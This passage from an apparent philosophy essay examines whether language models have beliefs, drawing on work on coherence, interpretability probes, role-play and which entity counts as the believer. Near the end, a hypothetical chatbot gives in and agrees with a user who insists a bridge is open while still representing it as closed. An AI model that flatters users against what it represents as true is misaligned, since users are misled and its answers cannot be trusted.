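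*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) objects that methods that look inside models for beliefs are too fragile, and that research should be grounded in behavior instead. The failed probe supports this objection. Herrmann and Levinstein can reply that their requirements exposed the failure, and that the "use" requirement already ties the internal state to behavior. The uniformity requirement is harder to defend. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it, since models seem to represent truth differently in plain and negated statements about cities. They also admit that the requirement is partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but they would be hard to find.

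### Which models ought to be coherent?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether coherence is something a model can fail at. A toaster isn't irrational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. They call such things "arational". A person who believes a contradiction is irrational, because the standards do apply. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is a representation that is defective if it is false. Imagining is different, since nothing is wrong with falsely imagining that one is a chef.
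2. Whether a state inside a model is defective depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A base model is supposed to match its training text. A false representation that helps it to do so is not defective.
4. So a base model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world, and standards of coherence don't apply to it.
5. Training for truthfulness can give a model's internal states the further job of being true. Those states can then be beliefs.
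6. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model with such beliefs ought to be coherent.

There are three ways to reach step 5: human feedback, a camera or other sensor that connects the model to the world, and training text chosen for its truth. Text that happens to be true isn't enough, because its truth has to be part of the reason for choosing it.

This reverses the original argument. A model's contradictory answers can be irrational only if it has beliefs that ought to agree, which a model trained to be truthful has and a base model does not.

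Herrmann and Levinstein make the best objection in their reply to other skeptics, where they argue that the goal of a process doesn't settle how the resulting system works. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people came to track the truth as a result, so training a model to predict text could also lead it to track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this and reply that, although a base model may track the truth very well, its false representations still aren't defective if they help it predict text.

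That answer leaves a problem with step 2. If the purpose of a state comes from the process that produced it, then the purpose of human beliefs would seem to be helping people have descendants. If human beliefs can aim at truth for some other reason, perhaps a base model's states can too.

Inconsistency is also hard to interpret in practice, because a tuned model has learned from both contradictory text and feedback that rewards truth. When it contradicts itself, its answers alone don't show whether it is being irrational or accurately reproducing contradictions in its training text.

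### Belief as the best prediction

Interpretationists, who follow Dennett, can attribute beliefs to a model without finding anything inside it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They argue that chatbots meet this standard in conversation. One can predict a great deal by assuming that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to follow the goals in its prompt. On this view, a contradiction counts against belief only to the extent that it makes the predictions less accurate.

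The classic objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. Its behavior would be as predictable as a person's, but few would say that it believes anything. One reply is that such a machine is impossible because there are far too many conversations to store, so a system that answers new questions well must work out its answers in some other way. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that a system's internal workings matter, at least as something that good predictions are evidence for. Goldstein and Levinstein examine both sides in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and are more confident that models represent the world than that they have stable dispositions to act.

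In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that sophisticated models fully understand language and have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They reject arguments from low-level details, such as the claim that a model is just a program that predicts words. They also reject what they call "Games of Lacks", in which a critic names something that models lack and says that thinking requires it. They usually answer that models do have it, or that thinking doesn't require it, often because some people lack it too. The argument from inconsistency is easy to answer in this way, since people also contradict themselves.

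This answer works against an objection based on any single failure, but people and models don't fail in the same ways. Few people would change their mind about a fact because a list used numbers instead of letters. Enough such differences might matter together, even if no single one does. Cappelen and Dever can reply that they already weigh the evidence as a whole, and that a model's many correct and useful answers count as evidence too.

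However, knowing things is not enough to show that models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing. Anyone who argues that models have beliefs has to show that they do more than carry information. One difference is that a model can combine stored information to answer a question nobody has asked before.

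### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. When the chatbot says that Paris is the capital of France, it is playing a knowledgeable assistant, who would say that. On this view, the character can appear to have beliefs, but the model that plays it has none.

Shanahan and colleagues use the example of twenty questions, the game that Luo and colleagues later used in their experiment. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user asks it to generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, so it never chose one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character the chatbot plays. The model keeps a range of possible characters open, and each reply narrows the range.

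If a language model only plays roles and has no beliefs of its own, a contradiction in its answers may only mean that it has switched roles, and would not be evidence that its beliefs are inconsistent.

The main objection is that the 2023 paper was mostly about base models, while developers now train chatbots to keep to one character. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review newer research, including a study of 275 roles in three open models. In each model, the internal activity for different roles varied most along a line from the usual assistant to characters such as ghosts and demons. A character that has its own place in the model's activity and returns across conversations is less like something improvised for the moment.

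Evidence is mixed on whether a model's internal representation of what is true changes when it plays a character. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin cite, models that played historical figures convincingly still represented most claims as true or false in the same way as they did before taking on the role. This suggests that a model represents what is true whatever part it plays. In another study, what a model represented as true changed with the character.

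Shanahan could accept that the assistant is very stable and still call it a character. His *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) suggests in a footnote that words like "believes" do little harm if people remember that they describe a role. But the difference between having beliefs and playing a character who has them matters less once the character can act. Shanahan and colleagues concede this about chatbots that can send email, since a message has the same effect whether the chatbot means it or only plays someone who does.

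### Whose belief is it?

If one person says that Oslo is in Norway and another says that it is in Sweden, neither has contradicted themselves. We therefore have to decide whether two of a model's answers came from the same believer before counting them as a contradiction.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) uses the term "quasi-belief" to leave open whether a model's beliefs are real. He argues that the believer, or quasi-believer, is the thread of a conversation rather than the model or the hardware. The same weights are used in millions of conversations and behave very differently in them. One computer may handle many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in different states. A thread can continue even if the company switches to another model halfway through.

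Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch produces a new believer. While a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. For instance, a model writing a line to rhyme with "grab it" may choose "rabbit" before it starts the line. A second model that takes over receives the words but not this plan, and might end the line with "habit".

They also gave Qwen3 32B a conversation that had led it to talk as if it were conscious. When they asked "Who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then kept the text the same but shifted the stored results for the model's earlier replies slightly toward the usual assistant. When they asked again, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the transcript isn't the only thing that connects one reply to the next.

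Beckmann and Butlin defend three candidates for the believer. One is a single conversation with a single model. The second is a persona, meaning a stable character, within one conversation. The third is a persona wherever it appears in the model's conversations. The table adds the weights for comparison and shows when two conflicting answers would belong to the same believer:

| The believer is | Answers in two conversations, same persona | Answers in one conversation, same persona | Answers in one conversation, before and after the persona changes |
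|---|---|---|---|
| the weights | same | same | same |
| one conversation | different | same | same |
| a persona in one conversation | different | same | different |
| a persona across conversations | same | same | different |

The last row has the odd result that if two users told the same persona incompatible things about recent news, it would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences.

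The choice matters a great deal for the argument from inconsistency, because most tests put related questions in separate conversations. If each conversation is a different believer, inconsistent answers in those tests don't show that any one believer is inconsistent. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave incoherent stock forecasts across separate sessions but nearly coherent ones within a single prompt.

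Treating each conversation as a separate believer can excuse too much inconsistency. If every conversation had its own believer and contained only one question, no model could contradict itself, but its beliefs would also predict nothing beyond a single reply. Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by requiring that the believer not be too small a part of the system. When two conversations contain the same information, different answers still show that the weights don't determine a single answer, even if neither believer is incoherent.

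### What would count as evidence?

For an interpretationist, the best evidence that a model has a belief is that attributing the belief predicts what the model does in new situations. If a model says that a bridge is closed and believes it, it should also plan a route around the bridge, warn a driver and decline a bet that the bridge is open. The evidence would count against belief if a simpler rule, such as "agrees with whatever the user said last", predicted the model's behavior just as well.

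Researchers looking for internal states need to find one that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and then change it. If the state is a belief about the bridge, changing it should alter the route, the warning and the bet. If only the answer to "Is the bridge closed?" changes, they have probably found a state tied to that sentence.

On Schwitzgebel's view, whether a model believes something depends more on its range of dispositions than on any one test. A model that says a bridge is closed but directs drivers across it is an in-between case, and whether it "really" believes this may have no answer.

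Hofweber and colleagues need evidence about training, so they suggest building models from scratch with artificial text that contains a known number of contradictions. If a model became more coherent than its text after being trained for truthfulness, that would suggest that the standards of rationality had some effect. Their first experiments of this kind left out the truthfulness training, and a model's probabilities reflected how incoherent its text was.

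Researchers can test the role-play view by generating a reply several times, with the model playing a different character each time. A belief that belongs to a character should change when the character does. If the same information guides the model's actions whichever character it plays, it is harder to say that only the character believes it.

These views can disagree about a single case. Suppose a user insists that the bridge is open, and the chatbot gives in and agrees, but its internal state still represents the bridge as closed and it still avoids the bridge when giving directions. An interpretationist and someone who looks for internal states would both say that it still believes the bridge is closed. If it instead sent the user over the bridge while the internal state stayed the same, the interpretationist would say that its belief had changed. The person who looks for internal states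 would first ask whether that state had ever guided the model's actions, because they wouldn't count it as a belief if it hadn't.
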